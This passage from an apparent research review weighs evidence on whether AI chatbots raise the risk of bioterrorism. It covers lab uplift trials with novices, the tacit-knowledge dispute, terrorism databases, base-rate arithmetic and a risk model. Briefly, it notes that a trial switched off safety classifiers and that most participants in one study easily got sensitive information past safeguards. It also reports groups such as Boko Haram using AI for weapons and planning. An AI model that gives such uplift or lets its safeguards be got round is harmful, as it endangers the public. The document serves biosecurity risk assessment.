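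The results on partial progress are more informative. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance, but its estimate is probably the best single summary of how much mid-2025 models helped novices. The models seem to have helped a little, and a fivefold effect on a typical task is very unlikely.

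The trial is now more than a year old, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, gives a reason to think that newer models would help more. Their team at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right components but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many had also requested wrong components, and then used those instead. Only 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on work may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

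Choosing the components requires only a computer, and the models often gave bad advice about it. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. No repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so nobody knows how large the effect would be today.

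Trials will probably keep falling behind the models. Four new frontier models came out during this trial. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. It proposes running perhaps two trials a year to check whether the cheaper benchmarks are still predictive.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Long before chatbots could give written advice, technical experts disagreed about how much it can achieve. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that threat assessments overrate instructions and underrate practice and organisation. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, has made a similar case. One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The Russian institute that designed it sent extensive protocols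 and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but staff there couldn't produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the whole transfer took five.

On this view, each person holds only part of the necessary knowledge and may not be aware of everything they are doing right. Some of the rest belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some depends on how an organisation arranges its work and lets people learn from each other. The precautions that keep a programme secret also hinder this learning. Making a pathogen is also only an early stage of making a weapon. Later stages need different skills, and someone has to fit all the stages together. An AI could give correct instructions for every stage and still leave most of these problems unsolved.

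Jia, Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, that tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and to follow a protocol reliably in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years, but in their view the simplest kinds of misuse don't require it. They note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory, however, so the numbers show that the skills are common but not that people easily acquire them alone.

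SecureBio designed the VCT to probe hands-on knowledge. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, suggests in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people call this knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, whereas a model can. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to defining tacit knowledge as tips that someone could have written down. She also thinks a person with no background can't tell which of an AI's tips are wrong, and the 2025 transcripts support that second point.

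Active Site's trial offers evidence for both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells with no teacher, although the researchers had expected this task to be hard because it relies on unwritten skills. But hardly anyone completed the core tasks, even though other people had built and stocked the laboratory. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that seeing a technique helps more than reading about it. Professional scientists may face a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

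Much of the dispute is over which attack to worry about. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes largely from organised programmes that tried to produce weapons, while Jia and colleagues consider the least demanding route to serious harm, so each could be right about their own case.

Repeating the trial with current models could settle part of the disagreement. Suppose 60 people again attempted the DNA task and nearly all chose the right components. If about 25 succeeded, bad advice would have been the main obstacle in 2025, and SecureBio's position would be much stronger. If still only 12 succeeded, the obstacle would have been practical skill. Adding a group of novices who had no AI but could exchange text messages with an experienced virologist would also help. If they did no better than people with the internet alone, then even the best written coaching can't achieve much in eight weeks.

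Testing the argument about organisation would require a different study, in which small teams with no experienced member set up a laboratory and complete a harmless project from start to finish, using procedures that others had developed elsewhere. If teams with good AI advice kept failing in moving from one stage to the next, that would strongly support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. If most of them finished within a few months, her argument would apply mainly to large programmes.

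### Assumptions about attackers in technical tests

Whoever designs one of these tests has to decide who the attacker is, which can't be established in a laboratory. Anthropic said it had strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 out of concern that the model might help people with basic STEM backgrounds "if they were to try" to develop weapons. The company's tests assume that someone is trying and examine what happens next. In a system card from early 2026, quoted by Transformer, Anthropic also admitted to having "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because it lacks access to restricted information.

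Active Site chose novices for its trial, which is reasonable if the main fear is that AI will give skills to people who already want to kill. But most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors. A trial of undergraduates is the wrong test if the most likely attacker is a resentful virologist.

The length of the trial also reflects an assumption about how long people would keep trying. Thirty-nine sessions of four hours come to 156 hours, or about one month of full-time work. That is roughly the minimum effort that would count as an attempt in Righetti's model, and the participants weren't allowed to study at home. Someone who kept going for a year might do much better. But the participants, 84% of whom attended at least 35 sessions, were paid an hourly wage and promised a bonus. A plotter without those incentives might give up sooner.

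The trial had a generous budget and gave participants a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that anyone could set up such a laboratory or complete a whole project. Because participants didn't have to do either, the results probably overstate how often an attacker with little money would succeed.

Active Site switched off the safety classifiers, which assumes that the attacker either gets past a company's safeguards or uses a model that has none. This may be realistic, since nearly 90% of the participants in Zhang's experiment reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite safeguards. But safeguards differ between models and change over time, so an estimator should include them as a separate factor and not assume that the public can get as much uplift as an unprotected model provides. Active Site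 also assumed an attacker of ordinary skill with chatbots. Its participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine.

The test's designers also choose the weapon, so a trial about making viruses has little bearing on someone who would choose a chemical, as Aum Shinrikyo did in Tokyo, or a gun. Even for biological weapons, most evaluations deal with designing and producing a pathogen, and Transformer reports Götting's view that the operational side is less well understood. A terrorism scholar could help most by reviewing the design before a trial begins, while the designers can still change the attacker's experience, deadline or weapon. Afterwards, the scholar can only say how closely the participants resembled the people in the case files.

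### Why uplift is not a change in annual risk

A future trial might find that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Multiplying the annual risk by five would then be right only if every attacker resembled the novices in the trial, all of them used AI, the other obstacles stayed the same, and the number of attempts didn't change. Righetti's baseline figures show how much the first condition matters. The table applies different uplifts to the laboratory success of the three groups in the GovAI model and holds everything else constant.

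| Effect of AI on laboratory success | Successful releases per year | Rise over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0077 | – |
| Five times higher for "others" only | 0.0087 | 14% |
| Five times higher for STEM graduates and "others" | 0.0150 | 95% |
| Twice as high for biology PhDs only | 0.0135 | 76% |

A fivefold uplift for people without a science background raises the total by only 14%, because they account for so little of the baseline. If STEM graduates also get this uplift, the total roughly doubles. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a similar increase, although they were estimating a different risk.

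The table assumes that every attacker uses AI. If only half of the STEM graduates and "others" did, a fivefold uplift would become threefold on average, and the total would rise by 47% instead of 95%.

All four rows also hold the attempt rate fixed. If the true radicalisation rates were a tenth of Righetti's values, every release figure in the table would be a tenth as large, and the percentages would stay the same. A perfect trial could therefore show that AI had nearly doubled the risk, but not whether the risk was now 1.5% or 0.15% a year.

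For the same reason, a trial that finds no uplift among novices doesn't show that AI has left the risk unchanged. Doubling the success rate of biology PhDs would add far more risk than a fivefold uplift for "others". PhDs may also get more out of the same model, because they are better at spotting its mistakes. METR expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

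## What terrorism scholars can establish about intent and base rates

No trial with novices or experts can measure how many people start a serious attempt. An estimator has to work that out from past cases and from people who have seen violent groups from the inside. Terrorism scholars have spent decades collecting both kinds of evidence. Their records show fairly well what attackers usually do, but only roughly how often anyone attempts something that has never succeeded. Estimates of that frequency depend heavily on which past events the estimator counts.

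### Databases, court files and interviews

Most of the counts come from four public collections. W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University compiled the oldest, a set of case histories called *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, in 1998. START, at the University of Maryland, built the Global Terrorism Database and two databases of CBRN events, one covering ideological attackers and the other covering criminals. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes both CBRN databases.

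| Collection | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Carus's case histories | Illicit use of biological agents since 1900, and threats or interest, whatever the motive | Chemical, radiological and nuclear cases |
| Global Terrorism Database | Terrorist attacks since 1970, including failed ones | Plots that never reached an attempt |
| CBRN event database | 593 ideologically motivated events from 1990 to 2024, including abandoned and foiled plots | Purely criminal cases |
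| Criminal CBRN database | 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023 | Ideologically motivated cases |

Carus graded each case by whether the evidence showed use, possession, or only a threat or an interest, so readers can discard the weaker cases. The far larger Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks, but very few involve disease. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the 2001 anthrax letters.

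The CBRN event database is the most useful of the four for estimating attempts, because it includes plots that failed early. Of its 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. In the rest, the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them. About 77% of the events involved a chemical and 22% a biological agent. Half of the biological cases involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and do not spread from person to person. Only 28 of the attacks used a biological agent, and since 2011 all of them have used toxins. In total, the attacks are known to have killed 546 people in 35 years, nearly all of them in 65 attacks.

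Before this database existed, most scholarship on CBRN terrorism relied on theory or a few famous cases, according to *Pick Your POICN*, the article that introduced an early version of it. Having hundreds of events is a great improvement, but the events are not all independent. Binder attributes the three main surges in attacks to the Aum Shinrikyo cult in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an insurgency. The historical rate would be quite different if the leaders of two or three organisations had chosen differently, so an analyst who treats every event as independent will be too confident in the average.

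Scholars can learn why people plot attacks from court files and interviews. A prosecutor may have the plotter's diary, purchases and search history, but the most useful biographies are often in pre-sentence reports, which courts keep private. A START database of 541 individual attackers and plotters has no education data for 393 of them. Binder thinks interviews with people in prison or recently released would help a lot, but they would be expensive and raise ethical problems. They also take time. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the work was possible only because she had studied the group for almost a decade.

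### Why the counts are too low

All of START's CBRN data come from open sources, so they omit events that were never made public. In the United States, local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated plots they handle themselves, and they may prefer not to publicise them. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a toxin that recurs in American criminal cases. There have been about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the rate of public incidents.

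That figure is an impression, and Righetti doesn't say what the specialists based it on. But Binder's criminal database supports the view that the public list is incomplete. About 29 of the 71 events in the criminal database involved a biological agent, always a toxin. Ricin accounts for 69% of those, or about 20 cases, most of them within a single decade. Not all the ricin cases were in the United States, though 62% of all events in the database were. A terrorism scholar searching only the ideological database would have missed all of these ricin cases. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) explains that its designers limited it to ideologically motivated events. Some of the apparent secrecy therefore comes from this restriction, which also excludes four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012.

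The rule matters most for lone attackers. Of the 184 people in START's actor database who worked alone, 136 had criminal motives, such as a grudge against an employer. Twelve individuals carried out plots that killed at least five people each, 203 in all, and all twelve were criminals. An estimate of how often people acting alone try to kill a crowd with poison should include these cases, but an estimate of how often anyone tries to start an epidemic might leave most of them out, because someone who poisons a workplace is usually targeting a particular victim or company.

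Under-reporting also varies between groups, which makes it hard to correct. All 22 anti-abortion events in the database are attacks rather than abandoned or foiled plots, compared with only 35% of the Islamist events. Anti-abortion extremists may have chosen easier methods, but another likely reason is that the police watched Islamists more closely and caught them earlier, while nobody noticed the plots that anti-abortion extremists dropped. An analyst also can't apply the 30-fold gap for ricin to viruses, because ricin plotters often post a letter or buy a suspicious item, while someone who reads about viruses for a month and loses interest may leave no trace.

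Only 32 plots are known to have been abandoned, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple considered ricin in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plan in 2017, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and went back to chemicals before the police intervened. Binder suspects that many successful bombers had also looked into CBRN weapons first. If so, interest in them is more common than the database suggests, but also shallow, because these people wanted to carry out an attack and weren't committed to a particular weapon.

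### How the reference class changes the attempt rate

There are no clear cases from which to calculate the radicalisation rate in Righetti's model, so Righetti used four substitutes. The table shows the resulting rates and the number of attempts each would imply among the 20 million STEM graduates in the GovAI model.

| Source of the rate | Attempts per million people per year | Implied attempts by STEM graduates |
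|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | 0.01 | One every 5 years |
| Other violence | 0.1 | Two a year |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002–0.01 | One every 2,500 years to one every 5 years |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters | 0.01–100 | One every 5 years to 2,000 a year |
| Value used in the model | 0.03 | Three every 5 years |

The rate from CBRN cases is based on 13 instances between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Dividing half the cases, or 6.5, by 21 million graduates and 30 years gives about 0.01 per million graduates per year. Many of these people probably had no interest in causing an epidemic, but others may have escaped notice, and Righetti assumes that the two errors roughly cancel. Rose Hadshar reviewed similar cases, asking whether each group would have chosen a pandemic agent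 if it could, and arrived at about 2.5 cases since 1970, of which only Aum Shinrikyo was a strong one. Her count gives a rate of 0.002 per million, a fifth of Righetti's, though both used similar records.

Among other kinds of violence, Righetti considered mass shootings, serial murder, pilots who deliberately crash their aircraft, and plots to assassinate US presidents, and chose the assassination plots as the closest match in frequency. But the rate given for these plots, 0.1 per million person-years, appears to be about 40 times too high because of an arithmetical error. The main text counts 32 plots per 400 million person-years. The appendix has 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults, which is one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million.

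This may have affected the model in a way that a virologist could not have spotted from the laboratory figures. The value for STEM graduates, 0.03, is almost exactly midway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. If Righetti chose it that way, the corrected midpoint would be 0.005. Reducing all three groups' rates by the same factor of six would lower the model's baseline from 0.15% a year to under 0.03%. The appendix also gives an overall best guess of one person in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million. Using that for STEM graduates and scaling the other groups to match would lower the baseline to 0.005%.

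The comparison with pilots also suggests that the model's rate for biology PhDs may be too high. Pilots are a good comparison because both groups have the means to kill many people through their ordinary work. Six commercial pilots are known to have tried to kill themselves and their passengers between 1970 and 2024, or about 0.3 per million pilots per year. The model gives PhDs the same rate, although Righetti expects epidemic terrorism to be more than ten times rarer than such attacks by pilots. At a tenth of the pilots' rate, PhDs would match STEM graduates, and the baseline would again fall to about 0.05%.

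In the calculation from beliefs, Righetti first used the sizes of online communities and search traffic to estimate that about 0.2% of American adults hold misanthropic, apocalyptic or radical environmentalist views whose extreme version might justify an epidemic. Between 2% and 8% of them might support the extreme version, judging by polls on other ideologies. Between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of those extremists might act in a given year, a range based on American jihadists and far-right extremists, and 10% to 50% of those who act might try to cause a pandemic. The median result is one attempt every ten years among all American adults. The weakest step is counting members of an internet forum as believers, since many of them are joking. The calculation also omits anyone with a purely personal motive, so Righetti regards it as a lower bound.

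The survey figures are the least credible. If 100 in every million STEM graduates made a serious attempt each year, there would be 2,000 attempts a year, over three times the total number of CBRN events of any kind that START found in 35 years. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question and treats their answers as an upper bound.

None of these reference classes is the correct one. Each assumes that a future attacker will resemble a particular group, such as past CBRN plotters, assassins, or the more violent members of an online subculture. Estimators should state this assumption before calculating the rate, since it's easy to find good reasons for a class once they like the rate it gives. It also helps to convert each rate into a number of events and ask whether scholars could have missed that many. At 0.03 per million per year, 20 million STEM graduates would have made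 about 18 serious attempts over the past 30 years. If scholars know of about two, then either about 16 stayed hidden or the rate is too high.

The same check doesn't work for biology PhDs because there are too few of them. Even if scholars were certain that none of 150,000 PhDs had made an attempt in 30 years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.67 per million, more than twice the model's value. Any rate for this group has to come from analogy or private information. Righetti notes that government agencies may be able to narrow the range, since they know about cases that never became public.

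### Eighty years without a deliberate epidemic

Some people prefer to estimate the base rate from final outcomes rather than attempts. Disease agents and toxins killed tens of thousands of people in twentieth-century warfare, mainly in Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War, according to Frischknecht's *The History of Biological Warfare*. There has been no known large-scale deliberate epidemic in the about 80 years since 1945.

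If the annual probability is p and stays constant, the chance of 80 years without an event is (1 − p)^80. The highest value of p that would still leave at least a 5% chance of such a record is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) = 3.7%

This 95% upper bound rules out very high estimates but none near the published ones. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the chance of 80 years without an epidemic is 92%, and if the risk is 1%, the chance is 45%. The record therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now assign a probability of about 67% to the lower one. A ratio of twenty to one would require about 330 years without an epidemic.

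A single best estimate requires a prior, which is a distribution of belief about p before seeing the data. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior when they know little beforehand. Here it has the same effect as adding half an event and half an uneventful year to the record, so the mean estimate is 0.5/81, or 0.6% a year. A uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, gives about twice that, 1/82 or 1.2%. The 95% credible interval under the Jeffreys prior runs from below 0.001% to about 3%.

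The 80-year window is also debatable. For most of that time nobody could build a virus from its genetic sequence, so an analyst might count only the last 20 years. The upper bound then rises to 14% and the Jeffreys mean to 2.4%, although nothing alarming has happened in those 20 years. With so little data, the estimate mostly reflects the prior. An agreed figure of 0.6% from this method should therefore carry very little weight against a model built from better evidence. It also can't be used to tell whether nobody has tried to cause an epidemic or everyone who tried has failed.

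### Is the wish to cause an epidemic rare?

Nearly all the experts Righetti interviewed thought that it is "exceptionally rare". They disagreed about whether that means once in a generation or practically never, and about whether the past is a good guide.

The best evidence that terrorists rarely attempt mass killing is what violent groups have done. Most terrorists want attention, concessions or recruits, and they don't try to kill as many people as possible. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian report in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade, and that most groups have shown little interest in biological weapons for mass killing. A contagious disease would also reach the attackers' own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State both directed their scientists towards chemicals or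 anthrax, which aren't contagious. Covid-19 showed how much damage a virus could do, but it does not seem to have made either group more interested in using one.

Those who expect more attempts say that this evidence concerns organisations, which have members, territory and a reputation to protect, and that a person acting alone has fewer people to protect. In 2018, Phil Torres collected 15 cases of people with some wish to destroy humanity or a large part of it, and quoted members of online communities who welcomed the idea of a new human virus. Righetti considered only about three of the 15 close matches for an epidemic terrorist, among them Ted Kaczynski and Seiichi Endo, who worked on biological weapons for Aum Shinrikyo. Both used other means to attack people, but might have been interested in viruses if the biology had been easier.

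The novelty of a method could deter attackers or attract them. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity, which suggests that violent groups are reluctant to try new methods. They later carried out the plan, which shows that groups can overcome this reluctance. Some people might choose a virus because nobody had done so before.

Intent also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and about half of the attackers were inspired by a group they had no connection to. Studies of suicide and public shootings suggest that news coverage can prompt imitation. An average over many years would have missed the rise in jihadist attacks and would also miss a sudden surge of interest in biological attacks. The possibility of waves is a reason to widen the range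 around an estimated attempt rate and to revise it often, but not to raise the middle estimate unless there is some sign that a wave has begun.

On balance, scholars have good evidence that organisations rarely want an epidemic, but little evidence about individuals. This limits what they can contribute to a model of lone attackers such as Righetti's, because much of what they know best is about organisations. Some individuals have openly wanted to kill everyone, but there are only a handful of known cases over half a century, and very few of these people did any work on a pathogen.

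### How terrorists choose technology

Research on weapon choice offers another way to judge intent, because it looks for reasons that would also apply to weapons nobody has used yet. Some of it uses the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is something an environment lets an animal do. A tree can be food, shelter or a lookout, depending on the animal. Similarly, a tool's uses depend on its user as well as its design, so its designer may not foresee them all. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that the Memopark, a pocket timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to expire, made a cheap and dependable bomb timer.

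The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed that terrorists prefer weapons that are multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe, a list whose initials spell "murderous". Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism and technology, similarly describes the technologies that violent groups take up as accessible, cheap, simple, transportable, concealable, effective, usable for many purposes, mature, commercially available and easy to customise.

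A contagious virus does badly on most of these criteria. It would be destructive and easy to hide, but it is hard to obtain, complicated, dangerous to its maker, and so unreliable that the attacker may not know whether it works until after its release. A chatbot does well on nearly all the criteria. The two lists therefore predict that terrorists will use AI widely for ordinary purposes but seldom to make a pathogen.

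That prediction is plausible, but nobody has validated either list. The criteria in both are unweighted, so an analyst can explain almost any choice afterwards by stressing the criteria that fit. The lists also describe typical attackers, whereas the risk of an engineered epidemic comes from very unusual ones. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, worked for years on weapons that were neither simple nor reliable. A group may also misjudge a tool. If a chatbot makes a virus look easy to produce, someone may start an attempt with no real chance of success, which would raise the attempt rate without adding many attacks. A terrorism scholar could test the lists by checking which criterion the plotters in the 32 abandoned CBRN plots mentioned when they gave up.

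### Records of terrorists using AI

Until recently, scholars found less use of AI than the lists predict. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, described adoption as slow and experimental. The Islamic State's branch in Khorasan used AI-generated newsreaders to claim attacks in 2024 but did not do so regularly. In early 2025, only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities included AI-generated content. Wells knew of three cases of violence in which the attacker had used AI to prepare: an explosion in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Finland, and a bomb thrown onto subway tracks in New York. AI did not seem to have provided anything in these cases that would have been hard to find elsewhere, and at least two of them may not have been terrorism.

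Wells also compared terrorists with organised criminals, who had taken up AI much faster for fraud, fake identities and hacking. The comparison weakens the idea that cost or old-fashioned leadership held terrorists back, since either should have held back established criminal gangs too. Wells suggests that terrorists may have been content with the methods they had.

Byman and Subrahmanian reached a similar view in July 2026. They describe terrorist groups as conservative organisations for which a failed experiment can be fatal, but which are good at adopting technology that others have already proved. They expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, and they agree with critics that claims about AI and terrorism often rest on worst-case speculation. One of their examples comes from a charge sheet in which Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025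 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build an explosive rocket. This is only an accusation, and it doesn't show whether the suspect would have managed with YouTube alone.

Juelich's study appeared in the same month and found much heavier use. It draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees described using AI for help with weapons, planning, security and reviews of completed missions. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that the groups had made AI use routine "through specialized units and internal training". A former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). That explanation of AI's appeal resembles items on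 Clarke and Newman's list. An earlier article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, had reported "little sophistication" in African groups' use of AI.

The disagreement comes partly from the method. Wells relied on public cases and online material, where propaganda is bound to be prominent because its makers want people to see it, while internal uses such as mission reviews go unpublished. Juelich learned about private uses by asking the people involved, and their accounts of dedicated units and training are much harder to dismiss than one person's story about a chatbot. Her study is strong evidence that a large armed group can make AI part of its everyday operations, and scholars who thought terrorist AI use was mostly propaganda should change their minds.

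The interviews are weaker evidence about how common or how helpful such use is. The 27 people were former members who were willing to talk, so their accounts can't show what share of fighters used AI, let alone what share of terrorists elsewhere. They may have exaggerated, and an interviewer can't easily check whether a chatbot's advice made a weapon work better. The dates are also unclear, which matters because models change every few months. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner puts them in 2025 and 2026. Boko Haram is an insurgency, with far more people and weapons than a lone plotter. The uses its former members described belong to conventional fighting, so they do little to show whether anyone in the group would try to start an epidemic.

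The broadest count is in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit. By July 2026 the group had counted over 30 publicly known cases of people using AI as an "operational assistant" for terrorist, extremist or other mass violence. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count is probably too low, for the same reasons as the ricin count. But it includes violence that many scholars wouldn't call terrorism, and the deaths linked to these cases might have happened without AI.

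The number of cases involving AI will almost certainly rise, whatever effect AI has on violence. Wells expected AI to turn up in more prosecutions because more people use it instead of a search engine, and investigators now have reason to look for it. Scholars can't tell from thirty cases with no comparison group whether AI helps attackers or attracts new ones. To measure whether it helps, they would need to compare similar plots with and without AI and see whether the plotters who used it got further or killed more people. They would also need to know whether the total number of plots had risen to tell whether AI attracts new attackers.

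Estimators can already use these records to estimate the share of attackers who use AI. The calculation of uplift for STEM graduates and "others" assumed first that all of them do, and then that only half do. After Juelich's interviews, a value near zero is hard to defend for organised groups, and a high value is reasonable for young people acting alone, who already use chatbots for so much else. But Boko Haram's use of ChatGPT is no reason to raise the estimated rate of attempts to cause an epidemic, because it is evidence of which tools the group uses and not of what it intends to do.

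## Questions that neither group can answer alone

Analysts can estimate the risk of AI misuse by multiplying the historical rate of attempts by the higher chance of success that AI provides. This estimate is right only if the number of people who try stays the same, and neither terrorism scholars nor technical experts can establish that from their own evidence.

### Why have attempts been so rare?

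According to Righetti, the usual explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has much less reason to begin than someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance. If this is right, the historical attempt rate comes from a period when the work was hard, and it will be too low an estimate of future attempts once AI makes the work easier.

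Alternatively, attempts at biological attacks may have been rare because violent people prefer simple weapons for reasons that have little to do with laboratory skill. A bomb works at once and kills the people the attacker chose, while a virus, however easy to make, takes weeks to spread and may reach the attacker's own family. If this explanation is right, the historical rate of attempts is still a fair guide to the future rate, and AI mainly helps the few people who would have tried anyway.

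Suppose that 200 people a year want to kill on a huge scale and that two of them start work on a virus. If difficulty alone deters the other 198, an AI that removed it could bring the number of attempts close to 200. If 190 of them rule out a virus because they want a weapon they can aim, and difficulty deters only eight, the number of attempts could rise to ten at most. The base rate is two a year in both cases, so counting past attempts more carefully can't show which is true.

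Abandoned plots are better evidence. A scholar can find out when a plotter stopped and what reason they gave, but plotters don't always understand why their work failed. A chemist or virologist can judge whether the obstacle was real and whether an AI could have removed it. Plotters who bought equipment, failed, and then turned to a bomb support the view that technical difficulty prevents these attacks, while those who chose a bomb before meeting any technical obstacle, because it suited them better, support the view that attackers prefer conventional weapons.

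Biology has also become easier without AI. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed pointed out that much of the evidence for tacit knowledge comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that protocols have since become simpler. Yet every biological attack that START has recorded since 2011 used a toxin rather than a pathogen. This is only mild evidence against the view that difficulty has held attackers back, because the work may still have been so hard that would-be attackers noticed no change.

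Whether people try to build a weapon depends on how hard they think it is, which a laboratory trial doesn't measure. Interviewers could ask imprisoned plotters how likely they thought they were to succeed with each weapon they considered, and a technical expert could compare the answers with the real chances. AI companies could check whether requests for help with pathogens become more common after they release a more capable model, although many of those requests would come from students and safety testers.

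The preference reading has better support for organisations, because al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists away from contagious weapons. The evidence doesn't settle the question for people acting alone, so an estimator should calculate the risk under both readings.

### What the AI scenario assumes about attempts

Righetti's main AI scenario shows how much depends on the choice. In a hypothetical trial, 11% of science graduates with AI can make a virus about as complex as influenza, compared with 1% without it. In a separate exercise, graduates using AI produce attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.05%.

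The table below rebuilds this result one assumption at a time, using the scenario's rounded values, which give a baseline of 0.16%. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Successful releases per year | Annual risk of an epidemic | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0081 | 0.16% | Both |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.0237 | 0.47% | A trial with graduates, and evidence on how long plotters persist |
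| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.0297 | 0.59% | A trial with trained biologists |
| "Others" rise from 0.1% to 1% | 0.0344 | 0.69% | A trial with people who have no science degree |
| Attempt rate doubles for STEM graduates and "others" | 0.0568 | 1.14% | Terrorism scholars and technical experts together |

If 11% of the 20 million STEM graduates can succeed in the laboratory, and 26% of those can also succeed operationally, 572,000 people could carry out an attack. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.0172 successful releases a year. PhDs add 0.0121 and "others" 0.0052, for a total of 0.0344. If each release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.69%. Doubling the attempt rate for the two groups without PhDs raises their contributions to 0.0343 and 0.0104, the total to 0.0568, and the risk to 1.14%, which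 is close to the 1.05% from the published simulations.

The imagined trial supports only the first of these changes. Righetti adds the increase for PhDs, reasoning that an AI able to teach graduates would probably help specialists too, though by a smaller factor. That is plausible, but a trial with graduates wouldn't test it.

Righetti keeps the chance of operational success the same, although the scenario includes an AI that is good at planning attacks. The 1% of graduates who can already make a virus are probably unusually able. If 11% could, the typical graduate who could make one would be less exceptional and worse at the rest of the plan. Righetti assumes that better planning advice roughly cancels this decline. Checking that assumption would take both someone who tests suppliers' screening and someone who knows how plotters get caught.

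The risk rises by 0.97 percentage points, of which the doubled attempt rate accounts for 0.45. Without the laboratory improvements, the same doubling would add only 0.04 points. Each assumption matters more when the other is true, so a technical expert and a terrorism scholar who each test one assumption alone may both report a modest effect. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million, but exceed 100,000 if both rise.

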